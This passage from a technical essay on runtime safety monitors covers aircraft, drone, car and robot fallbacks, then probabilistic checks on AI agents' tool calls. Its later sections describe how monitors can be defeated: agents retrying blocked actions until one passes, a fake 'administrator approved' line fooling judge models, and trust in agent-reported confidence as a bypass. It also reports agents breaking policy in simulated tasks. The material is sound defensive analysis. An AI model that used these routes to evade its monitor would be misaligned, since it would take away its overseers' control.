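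Let S be the fallback's safety envelope, the states from which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. In state x, the monitor accepts a command u only if

f(x, u, w) is in S for every disturbance w that the assumptions allow

where f gives the state one step later. In other words, the fallback must still work after one more step.

Suppose the machine starts in S. If a command passes the test, the machine will still be in S after the step, whatever the disturbance. If the command fails, the fallback takes over from the current state, which is also in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine never becomes unrecoverable. The proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it would hold even if they were chosen to cause an accident.

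Real monitors check at intervals, and the machine keeps moving in between. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof checker to verify the general scheme with this delay included. One of their examples is a drone facing another that is flying straight towards it. The untrusted controller may do anything up to a top speed V, and the fallback moves the drone sideways with acceleration A. To keep the two at least a distance D apart, the fallback must take over before the gap shrinks to

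D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where τ is the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D, and 2V is the fastest the gap can close.

With D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s and A = 4 m/s², the sideways move takes 5 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second must act at 254 m, and one that checks once a second must act at 290 m. Most of this distance comes from assuming that both drones fly at top speed. The monitor acts at the same distance even if they are flying at half that speed, so the bound is looser than necessary.

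Engineers now use the same design for neural networks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built it for two machines with learned controllers (*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, 2026). One was a *Furuta pendulum*, a rod attached to an arm that a motor swings to keep the rod upright. The other was a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In their experiments, the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned part in both machines.

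For the pendulum, the monitor used a Lyapunov function to find states from which the fallback was certain to restore balance. This method is conservative because it finds only some of the states from which the fallback could recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated to describe in equations, so the researchers set limits on things like its speed and its distance from obstacles. Those limits are sensible, but the guarantee is weaker because it depends on how well the engineers chose them.

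They also separated the two controllers inside a single chip. The neural network ran under Linux, in a section with its own memory and processors. The monitor and the fallback ran in another section, which also handled the sensors and motor controls. A crash or cyberattack in the first section should not reach the second. This separation protects against a different kind of shared failure from the one in the 2023 crash. If a sensor supplies wrong data, both controllers still receive it.

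### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Auto GCAS either leaves the pilot alone or takes over completely. A monitor can also adjust a command just enough to make it safe. Engineers usually do this with a *control barrier function*, a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive inside the safety envelope and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

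dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The state may move towards the edge of the envelope, where h is zero, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer, so it never crosses. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the untrusted controller requested.

A spacecraft approaching an obstacle is a simple case. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the closing speed, and let the thrusters brake at up to a. The craft can stop in time if v²/(2a) is no more than d, so a suitable function is

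h = 2ad − v²

If u is the requested acceleration towards the obstacle, then dh/dt = −2v(a + u), and the condition becomes

u ≤ −a + αh/(2v)

Suppose a is 1 m/s², α is 0.5 per second, and the craft is closing at 6 m/s with its engines off, so the requested acceleration is zero. The filter changes nothing while the craft is more than 30 m away. If the craft is still closing at 6 m/s at 24 m, the filter applies half of the available braking, and at 18 m it applies all of it. A Simplex monitor would let the craft coast until 18 m and then apply full braking.

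The filter starts earlier and intervenes more gently, and a larger α makes it start later. Passengers in a car would probably prefer gentle corrections, but a fighter pilot flying low would not, because small corrections well before the last moment are the interference that Auto GCAS has to avoid. The filter also takes more computation.

The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it can handle commands from strangers. The Robotarium is a laboratory where people run experiments on a swarm of small robots over the internet, and a filter of this kind keeps their programs from making the robots collide. Engineers still have to find h, which is as difficult as finding a barrier certificate, and the condition must leave at least one command that the machine can carry out. For the spacecraft, full braking always meets the condition, so it has a fallback without a separate controller.

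### When no fallback is safe

A fallback has to end in a state the machine can safely stay in. A rover can stop, a drone can land, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of other craft. An aeroplane can circle, but only until its fuel runs out. A car can stop at the roadside, but its safety still depends on how other road users behave.

Sometimes such an end state exists, but engineers cannot verify in advance that a controller will always reach it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this check during operation instead. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and an unverified planner adds further commands that should then bring the machine to safety. A monitor simulates the whole sequence or, if there are disturbances, computes the set of states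 the machine could reach. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed.

Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing an accident, provided that the machine starts with one safe sequence and the monitor's model is accurate. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle and two collided. With the monitor in place, all 15 crossed with at least 1,500 feet between them. A monitor that rejected every new command would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never overrules the main controller if that controller always leaves a way out and the planner and the monitor always recognise one.

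None of this helps when no safe end state exists, because then there is no first sequence to store. Shutting down a reactor, for example, does not stop the decay heat. An AI agent cannot take back a payment or an email by stopping, so a monitor has to check each action before it happens, even when the agent keeps proposing new versions of an action the monitor has refused. In these cases the verifier has to bound the consequences before the action begins, as reactor analysts do, or block the action.

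## A self-driving car's safe distance from the car ahead

Auto GCAS can calculate its escape because mountains do not move. A car shares the road with drivers who may brake or swerve at any moment, for reasons it cannot observe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driving among them without forecasting what they will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS for Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

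They wanted self-driving cars to have at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. They estimated that supporting such a claim would take about a billion hours of test driving, or 30 billion miles, and that testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Under the reasoning behind the reactor analysts' 59 runs, 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours without a fatal accident.

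RSS instead assumes limits on what other drivers do, such as how hard they brake, and requires the car to leave enough room for any behavior within those limits. Its five rules say that the car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

### The four terms of the formula

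The first rule needs a safe following distance. Suppose the lead car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, at b_max. The following car, travelling at v_r, takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. Four distances matter:

- v_r·ρ, which the following car covers during its response at its original speed
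- ½·a·ρ², which it adds by accelerating
- (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min), which it needs to stop from its new, higher speed
- v_f²/(2·b_max), which the lead car covers before it stops

The first three use up the gap and the last one adds to it, so the safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough if the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the lead car's hardest braking. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car is the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

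If the follower has the better brakes, the cars can collide before either has stopped. Take two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 3 m/s², where the lead car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s² or more. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the follower gains 2.4 m on the lead car before slowing to the same speed. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the analysis missed this case and added a second formula to cover it.

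When the distance falls below d, the car must respond within ρ and keep braking at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the car never hits the one in front has the same form as the proof for a runtime monitor. With several cars nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest, so the computation grows linearly with the number of cars.

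Choosing the car's moves is much harder than checking its following distance. Mobileye says the planner has to reason about what happens next, which depends partly on the car's own decisions. The company told investors that it had built simulators to train the planner, and that they can run a billion hours of driving overnight. Checking the following distance takes one line of arithmetic, which is strong evidence against the parity argument as long as the assumed limits hold.

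### Forty-two metres or eighty-three

Let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during the response, and lead-car braking of up to 8 m/s². If the follower is sure of braking at only 4 m/s², then

d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 m

If the self-driving car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 82.7 m and d is about 42 m. The table repeats the calculation for other limits on the lead car's braking.

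| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Follower sure of 4 m/s² | Follower sure of 6 m/s² | Follower sure of 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 42 m | 21 m |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 53 m | 32 m |
| 12 m/s² | 102 m | 61 m | 40 m |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 139 m | 98 m | 77 m |

All the entries are equally well proved, but they differ greatly in how the car would fit into traffic. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found that drivers on highways follow at 1.42 seconds on average, which is about 43 m at this speed. A car that keeps 42 m therefore follows about as closely as the average driver, while one that keeps 83 m leaves room for others to pull in ahead of it and has to slow down each time to restore the distance. If every car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour when they keep 42 m apart and about 1,200 when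 they keep 83 m.

Real conditions vary far more than those in the table. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car could brake. The longest distance applies when the following car is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip. They point out that nobody would tolerate a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day just in case there was ice.

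Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small classes, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and to prove a separate bound for each. The car then has to judge which class it is in, and it can't be certain. A bridge may be icy when the road before it is not, so in near-freezing weather the car would switch to a more cautious class before reaching a bridge. I think this is an improvement, though the guarantee now depends on how well the car judges the road.

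Developers have often chosen the assumptions to fit a distance they already considered reasonable. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speedometer reading, which is 50 m at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the follower's guaranteed braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches this rule, and its values give 48 m. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open software library for RSS, suggests more cautious starting values: a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking between 4 and 8 m/s². At 30 m/s these give 116 m. Intel warns that assuming too wide a range of braking would keep a car out of dense traffic, but also that some modern cars can brake at 12 m/s².

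The sideways limits show the same thing more clearly. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre to spare on each side. Intel assumes that other drivers take 2 seconds to respond, so a car that starts drifting sideways at 1 m/s² would cover 2 m before its driver corrected it. If cars had to allow for that much drift, none could overtake another in the next lane. Intel therefore assumes a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², so that the drifting car covers 0.4 m during the response and 0.1 m while correcting, exactly the half metre available. Intel chose this limit to fit the width of the lane, and any driver who swerves will exceed it.

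Measurements of real driving can make the limits more realistic. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits them to recordings from Los Angeles, and *SafeCast* (2025) infers them from the recent movements of nearby vehicles, partly to make the rules less conservative. Limits set this way are estimates, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard.

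The required response can also make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier safety monitor for self-driving cars that could intervene only by ordering a full stop. The monitor slowed the car's progress considerably even when nothing was faulty.

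### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, because the limits determine what any driver may assume about the others. The main standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, does little to set them. Published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in April 2022, it lists common situations and specifies which aspects of other people's behaviour a developer must assume limits on. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. The overview by IEEE (2022) gives this limit as a symbol, without a number.

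The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This is a judgement about frequency, like the NRC's proposed thresholds for reactor accidents, but the definition sets no rate below which a behaviour can be ignored. IEEE (2024) later published guidance on choosing values. IEEE's working group also excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard, and says that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

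In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two regulations that contained such assumptions. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That assumption would add 11 m to the distances in the top row of the table. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

RSS has spread further in industry than in law. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* says a Chinese industry alliance has approved a standard based on it. Mobileye was already using RSS in its test fleet in 2019, and Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) lists it as the company's protection against planning errors. Volkswagen's MOIA uses Mobileye's self-driving technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. Mobileye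 plans to open its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, according to Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026). MOIA and Mobileye's own service will presumably both use RSS.

### The robot that cannot move

Pedestrians are harder to bound than cars because they can turn in any direction and change speed almost at once. IEEE collected measurements that include average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running into the road, about as fast as the fastest sprinter on record. If a car needs 2 seconds to stop, a walker at 1.5 m/s can cover 3 m in that time, and the runner can cover about 25 m. A car that allowed for the runner's speed would have to slow down for everyone within 25 m of its path. Koopman and colleagues similarly say that if drivers treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out, there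 would be gridlock 24 hours a day.

In a crowd, this much caution can stop a robot completely. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. Suppose that people stand scattered at random in a hall, one for every ten square metres, and that each might set off in any direction at 1.5 m/s. After t seconds, a person could be anywhere in a circle of radius 1.5t metres. The share of the floor that lies outside all the circles is

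exp(−0.1·π·(1.5t)²)

which is 49 per cent after one second, 6 per cent after two and 0.2 per cent after three. A robot that wants a path guaranteed clear for three seconds will find none, even though the hall is nearly empty. *Frozone* (2020) describes such robots as halting or moving back and forth indefinitely, and it is concerned with crowds up to twenty times as dense.

Better prediction would shrink the circles, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even a perfect forecast of every person's path would not be enough if the robot has no model of how people cooperate with it. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough to walk through until somebody starts walking and the others make room. A forecast that wrongly assumes people ignore the robot will therefore show no way through, however precise it is.

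One way to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd is to model the robot and the people together. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes one such method, Interactive Gaussian Processes, which assumes that everyone cooperates to create workable paths. It also describes a robot that asks people to move or touches them lightly. Frozone doesn't rely on cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians might trap the robot and steers around those places, but it is meant only to make freezing rarer, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

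Assuming that people will cooperate lets the robot move, just as assuming a braking limit lets a car move, because both assumptions rule out some of what people could do. Cooperation is a weaker basis for a guarantee, though. Tyres and road surfaces limit how hard a car can brake, but nothing physical makes a person step aside, and someone looking at a phone may not. The verifier also needs a model of how people react, which requires some of the prediction that a bound was supposed to avoid. The parity argument is stronger for the robot than for a car on the highway.

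RSS also relies on limited cooperation. A car may move into a gap if the driver behind can respond in time, within the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as overcautious a rule that would allow lane changes only when nobody behind has to slow down, because a car obeying it could wait forever in heavy traffic.

### Blameless and still hit

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. If one of them swerves into it, the car may have nowhere to go, and it can rule this out only by staying parked. If everyone followed the rules and the limits held, there would be no collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that when there is a collision,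 the responsibility falls on whoever failed to respond properly to the danger.

A car can also obey the rule and still hit the car ahead. Suppose it is following at the 42 m in the example when a boulder falls in front of the lead car, which stops instantly. If the follower responds in the worst way the formula allows, it hits the lead car at about 26 m/s, having lost very little speed. The follower kept the required distance and responded as required, but the lead car slowed down faster than the maximum rate assumed in the rule.

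A smaller breach can also cause a crash. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the same follower hits it at nearly 12 m/s, or 42 km/h. In practice, the follower would probably avoid the collision. If it holds its speed during the response instead of accelerating, and brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, it stops with 15 m to spare. As in the old reactor calculations, pessimism about one quantity offsets optimism about another, but nobody can count on that in advance.

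Regulators who want to know whether the rule makes roads safer need to count all of a self-driving car's collisions, not just the ones it is to blame for. A car that brakes hard whenever the rule requires it might be hit from behind more often than a car with a human driver. Under RSS the car behind would usually be responsible, so a count based on blame would leave out most of these collisions.

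## AI agents whose actions are allowed only below a risk limit

RSS turns uncertainty about other drivers into fixed limits, such as the hardest braking a car must allow for. Some uncertainties cannot be reduced to such limits. If a detector gives a 20 per cent chance that a file contains confidential data, a verifier cannot establish that sending the file is safe. It can only bound the probability that sending it will break a rule.

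AI agents are language models that act through *tool calls*, such as commands to read a file, send an email or change a booking. Without supervision, they break rules fairly often. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks, and a judging model flagged a call that violated the policy in 9.7 per cent of episodes. Many of these calls changed a record without the customer's confirmation.

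A runtime monitor can check each call an agent makes before letting it run. This is easy when the rule concerns something the monitor can record. For example, a monitor can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one person by keeping a running total (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). In *NOMOS* (2026), one such check took only 3 microseconds per decision, while a verifier built from a language model needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and did not significantly improve the agents' success at their tasks.

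Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor that acts before the call. One of Ray's examples is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor has to release the payment before anyone can know whether the confirmation will come. Other rules depend on facts that only a fallible judge can supply, such as whether an email contains personal data.

### The worst case for one shared file

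*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, describes a monitor for rules that depend on uncertain facts. Before each tool call, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would break the policy, and it blocks the call if the bound is too high. The calculation does not require errors in the monitor's information to be independent of one another.

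A simpler monitor would turn each probability into a yes or a no, for example by ignoring anything below 50 per cent. If a classifier gave one message a 45 per cent chance of containing company secrets and another 25 per cent, that monitor would let an agent send both to an outside service, although the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70 per cent.

The paper's main example is an agent that has to send a document to an outside vendor. The agent runs a redaction tool on a.txt, combines the result with b.txt, copies the combined file and sends the copy. A classifier gives a 0.9 probability that a.txt is sensitive and 0.2 that b.txt is. The redaction tool has failed 10% of the time. The sent file is sensitive if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails.

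These three numbers don't determine the probability of a leak, which also depends on how often the events coincide. The table shows the worst case consistent with them, as counts out of 100 runs.

| Runs | a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 20 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

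The leak probability is 0.300. No arrangement can give a higher one, because every leak requires either a failed redaction (10 runs) or a sensitive b.txt (20 runs).

If the three events were independent, the first route to a leak would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. A company that blocks anything with a leak probability of 30 per cent or more would stop the file in the first case and send it in this one.

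The gap can be much wider when the agent runs the redaction tool twice on the same file. If the two runs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But a tool that overlooks some kind of personal data the first time will probably overlook it again, so the true probability may still be 10 per cent.

### From every combination to every pair

The monitor could find the worst arrangement exactly with a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which every condition is a plain sum. The unknowns are the probabilities of all the combinations of facts. They must add up to 1 and agree with the stated probability, or range, for each starting fact. Any combination that contradicts the rules, such as one in which b.txt is sensitive but the combined file is not, gets a probability of zero. The monitor then maximises the total probability of the combinations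 that contain a leak.

Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The example has six facts, counting the intermediate files, so it has 64 combinations. Twelve facts give 4,096, and fifty give about 10^15, too many to check while an agent waits.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep track of only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together. For fifty facts that is 1,275 numbers. The rules still fit, because any rule can be broken into steps that combine at most two facts, and such a step needs only the pair:

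P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The table of pairs must also give a non-negative average for the square of any weighted sum of the facts, as real probabilities always do. A table that meets this condition is *positive semidefinite*, and the optimisation is a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

Like a box around a reachable set, this relaxation is sound because it includes every real case. Every real arrangement of probabilities produces a table that meets the conditions, so the worst permitted table is at least as bad as the worst real arrangement. Some permitted tables match no real arrangement, which makes the bound looser.

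The bound can be very loose. In the file-sharing example, the conditions printed in the paper would alone allow a leak probability of almost 50 per cent, partly because they let the entry for two facts being true together fall below zero. Requiring that entry to be at least zero, and no larger than the probability of either fact, brings the bound back to 30 per cent.

### Near-perfect scores on small tasks

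Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on two sets of agent tasks. They used 197 sequences of shell commands from Intercode, each with an added final step that shared the output, and 377 recorded agent runs from ATBench, some of which already send data outside. The table gives the results when the monitor had to block any action with a worst-case risk above 20 per cent.

| Method | Intercode: violations blocked | Intercode: blocks that were justified | ATBench: violations blocked | ATBench: blocks that were justified |
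|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier robust method | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no thresholds | 72% | 99% | 84% | 100% |

The semidefinite bound took an average of 0.22 seconds for an Intercode task and 0.30 seconds for an ATBench task. Praline took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds, and sometimes timed out and fell back on a looser bound. With risk limits of 50 and 80 per cent, the semidefinite bound still blocked every violation, and at least 98 per cent of its blocks were justified. Scores this high suggest that the tested program was tighter than the printed conditions.

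The scores are weak evidence about real leaks. The researchers generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random. They counted an action as a violation if the exact linear program put its worst-case risk above the limit, so a score of 100 per cent means that the fast calculation led to the same decisions as the slow one. They also left out every task with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program could not handle them. A limit of 20 per cent, the strictest they tried, would also be very lenient for a reactor or an aircraft.

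Assuming independence can also overstate risk. If the files are known to be sensitive together, perhaps because they come from the same folder, merging them adds less risk than independence implies. In a version of the Intercode tasks with this dependence built in, only 61 per cent of the blocks made under independence were justified at the 20 per cent limit, compared with 98 per cent for the semidefinite bound. Giving the verifier information about how errors are related therefore lets it safely approve more actions.

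The bound also depends on the error rates used to calculate it. An engineer can measure these on test cases, and *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) gives the same figure as the reactor analysts, about 59 clean tests for a false-approval rate of at most 5 per cent. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues take the error rates as given, so their bound holds only if attackers cannot change them. In Ray's experiments, adding one short line claiming that an administrator had approved the action raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judging models.

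The monitor also needs a model of what each tool does to the data. A copy command is simple to model, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

### Twenty risks of 5 per cent

Solko-Breslin and colleagues name long runs as the main limitation of their method. When an agent keeps merging data from many sources, the bound can climb to 1 even if every starting probability is small, such as a 5 per cent chance that each file is confidential.

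| Files merged | If they are always confidential together | If they are independent | If no two are ever confidential together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

With 20 files, the worst case is that exactly one is confidential every time. A monitor given only the 20 separate probabilities can't rule this out, so its bound is 100 per cent and it has to refuse. Tightening the bound would require information about how the risks are related, which better mathematics can't supply. To keep the worst case for 20 files at 5 per cent, each risk would have to be at most 0.25 per cent, and showing that by testing takes about 1,200 clean trials instead of 59.

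*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that direct measurements of how errors are related in deployed agents remain scarce, and that even a modest correlation can matter a great deal over a long run. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a system that first classifies network traffic and then names the type of attack. The correlation between errors at the two stages averaged 0.30. Auditing both stages together gave a bound 13.7 per cent tighter than adding up their separate risks. When the auditor had only a separate certificate for each stage and a limit on how often the errors overlap, the bound was on average 0.6 per cent tighter. Li also proved that with three or more stages, knowing how every pair of errors is related is not enough to determine the total risk.

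Testing complete runs is one way to avoid adding up the risks of individual steps. Fifty-nine clean runs then support the same claim as in the reactor analysis, however many steps each run has. Ray and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) both describe similar methods, which calibrate a monitor on whole runs.

Calibration can still produce a useless monitor if there are too few examples. Ray had 23 judging models score 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones, then set each judge's threshold so that it should miss at most 5 per cent of the malicious requests. Every judge had to block everything. The small number of examples is enough to explain this. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which leaves 17 or 18 malicious requests. Even if a judge catches all 18, the standard formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 19 on its miss rate, or 5.3 per cent, which is above the limit. With the limit at 10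 per cent, one of the better judges could let some requests through, but it still blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary ones.

These methods also assume that future runs will resemble past ones. When Li moved a calibrated classifier to traffic from a different dataset, its guarantee failed on every example in all 12 tests, even where it still classified 78 per cent of the traffic correctly. Replacing the agent with a newer model could change the runs just as much.

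### When a blocked agent tries again

An agent whose action is blocked usually tries another. The DeepMind monitor encourages this by sending the agent feedback about the block. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that, after rejecting a step, gets an alternative from the agent and applies the same check to it.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how retries can undo a guarantee. Take a test that wrongly approves a harmful action 5 per cent of the time, and an agent in a situation where everything it proposes is harmful. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

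1 − 0.95^k

which is 40 per cent for 10 proposals and 92 per cent for 50. The agent needs no bad intentions. It only has to keep proposing different actions and carry out the first one that passes.

Retries add no risk if the errors always coincide, but if they never do, the risk is 5 per cent times the number of proposals and reaches 100 per cent at the twentieth. The arithmetic is the same as for the merged files, but here the risk accumulates within a single step, before the agent acts.

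Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Ray reran an agent with and without a strict monitor on tasks containing malicious text meant to hijack it. The attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs without the monitor and in 4 of 949 with it, but the monitor also blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. Testing the monitor on recordings of an unmonitored agent would have missed those five.

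### Certifying a set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor first work out the whole set of actions it would accept. The 5 per cent limit then applies to the chance that this set contains even one harmful action. An agent can propose as many actions as it likes, but it can carry out only those in the set, so if the set contains no harmful actions, every action it carries out is harmless.

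They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every possible generator. The agent can carry out a harmful proposal only if the set contains it, so the risk is at most the chance that the set contains a harmful action. The risk can equal that chance, because a generator with access to the true situation could propose a harmful action whenever the set contained one.

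Certifying a set of actions is harder than testing one. Suppose an agent could send any of 50 files, and the monitor judges each file separately, with no information about how its errors are related. To keep the total chance of a wrongful approval at 5 per cent, the monitor must keep the chance for each file to 0.1 per cent. Showing that it does so takes about 3,000 tests without a wrongful approval, and so strict a limit also makes the monitor refuse more harmless files.

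Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor use statistics only to estimate the situation. The monitor keeps a list of situations it has not ruled out, built so that the true one has, say, a 95 per cent chance of staying on the list throughout the run. It then permits only actions that are safe in every situation on the list, which it can check by ordinary calculation. Retries and additional steps do not increase the 5 per cent risk. The list is difficult to build because the 95 per cent probability must hold whatever the agent does.

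The resulting limit on the risk of a violation is the same for every generator, even a hostile one that replaces the original mid-run. The monitor does not have to predict or interpret the agent's plans, so the parity argument fails here for the same reason as with the Simplex architecture. But the monitor does need a specification of which actions are safe in which situations, and Wan and colleagues leave that to the system's designer. For a rule about confidential files, the designer can mostly derive the specification from the rule itself, but no one has a list of which actions are safe for the wider world.

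The guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the monitor and that nothing the agent outputs can loosen the check. If the monitor skipped the check whenever the agent reported high confidence, a hostile agent could evade it by reporting high confidence. The guarantee does not cover any action that bypasses the monitor. Similar assumptions about bypass and isolation failed in incidents disclosed in 2026, including those in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

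*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a robot controller whose guarantee likewise covers anything its largest component might do. A large model processes the camera image and the instructions, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small neural network. The small network also receives safety readings, such as laser distance measurements, and selects the movement. A verification tool checks the small network against every list the large model could send, including lists that result from a misread image. In regions the tool cannot certify, a runtime shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones.

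The shielded robots had no safety violations in the tests. The tool finds safe regions by a partly random method, so its certificate is weaker than the proofs for the collision-avoidance networks. It guarantees only that, with high probability, very little of the certified region is unsafe.

### Two situations that look alike

A monitor can approve an action correctly only if its evidence distinguishes the situations in which the action is safe from those in which it is harmful. Wan and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. Take one situation in which an action is safe and another in which the same action is harmful. Then

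false-approval risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

The first term is the limit on how often the monitor may accept a harmful action in the second situation. Lost usefulness is how often the monitor refuses the safe action in the first situation. Distinguishability is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of observations. It is 0 if every set of observations is equally likely in both situations and 1 if the evidence always shows which situation the monitor is in.

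To see why, suppose the monitor approves the action 90 per cent of the time when it is safe, so the lost usefulness is 10 per cent. Because the monitor decides only from its evidence, a distinguishability of 30 per cent means its approval rate can be at most 30 points lower in the harmful situation, or at least 60 per cent. Each of those approvals is false, so the false-approval risk is at least 60 per cent. Lost usefulness, distinguishability and false-approval risk therefore add up to at least 100 per cent. The argument works for any numbers and any method of deciding, so a more intelligent monitor with the same evidence faces the same limit.

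A monitor with poor evidence can therefore keep false approvals rare only by refusing most safe actions, which makes it of little use. For example, if distinguishability is 30 per cent and the monitor may approve at most 5 per cent of harmful actions, it must refuse at least 65 per cent of safe ones.

Monitors often have less evidence than they could. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examined 43 rules for an airline's customer-service agent and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A monitor given only the pending call can't determine whether the customer agreed to it. Since the same call may be allowed or forbidden, distinguishability is zero, and the false-approval and refusal rates must add up to at least 100 per cent. Giving the monitor the conversation would help with such rules and take far less work than building a better monitor.

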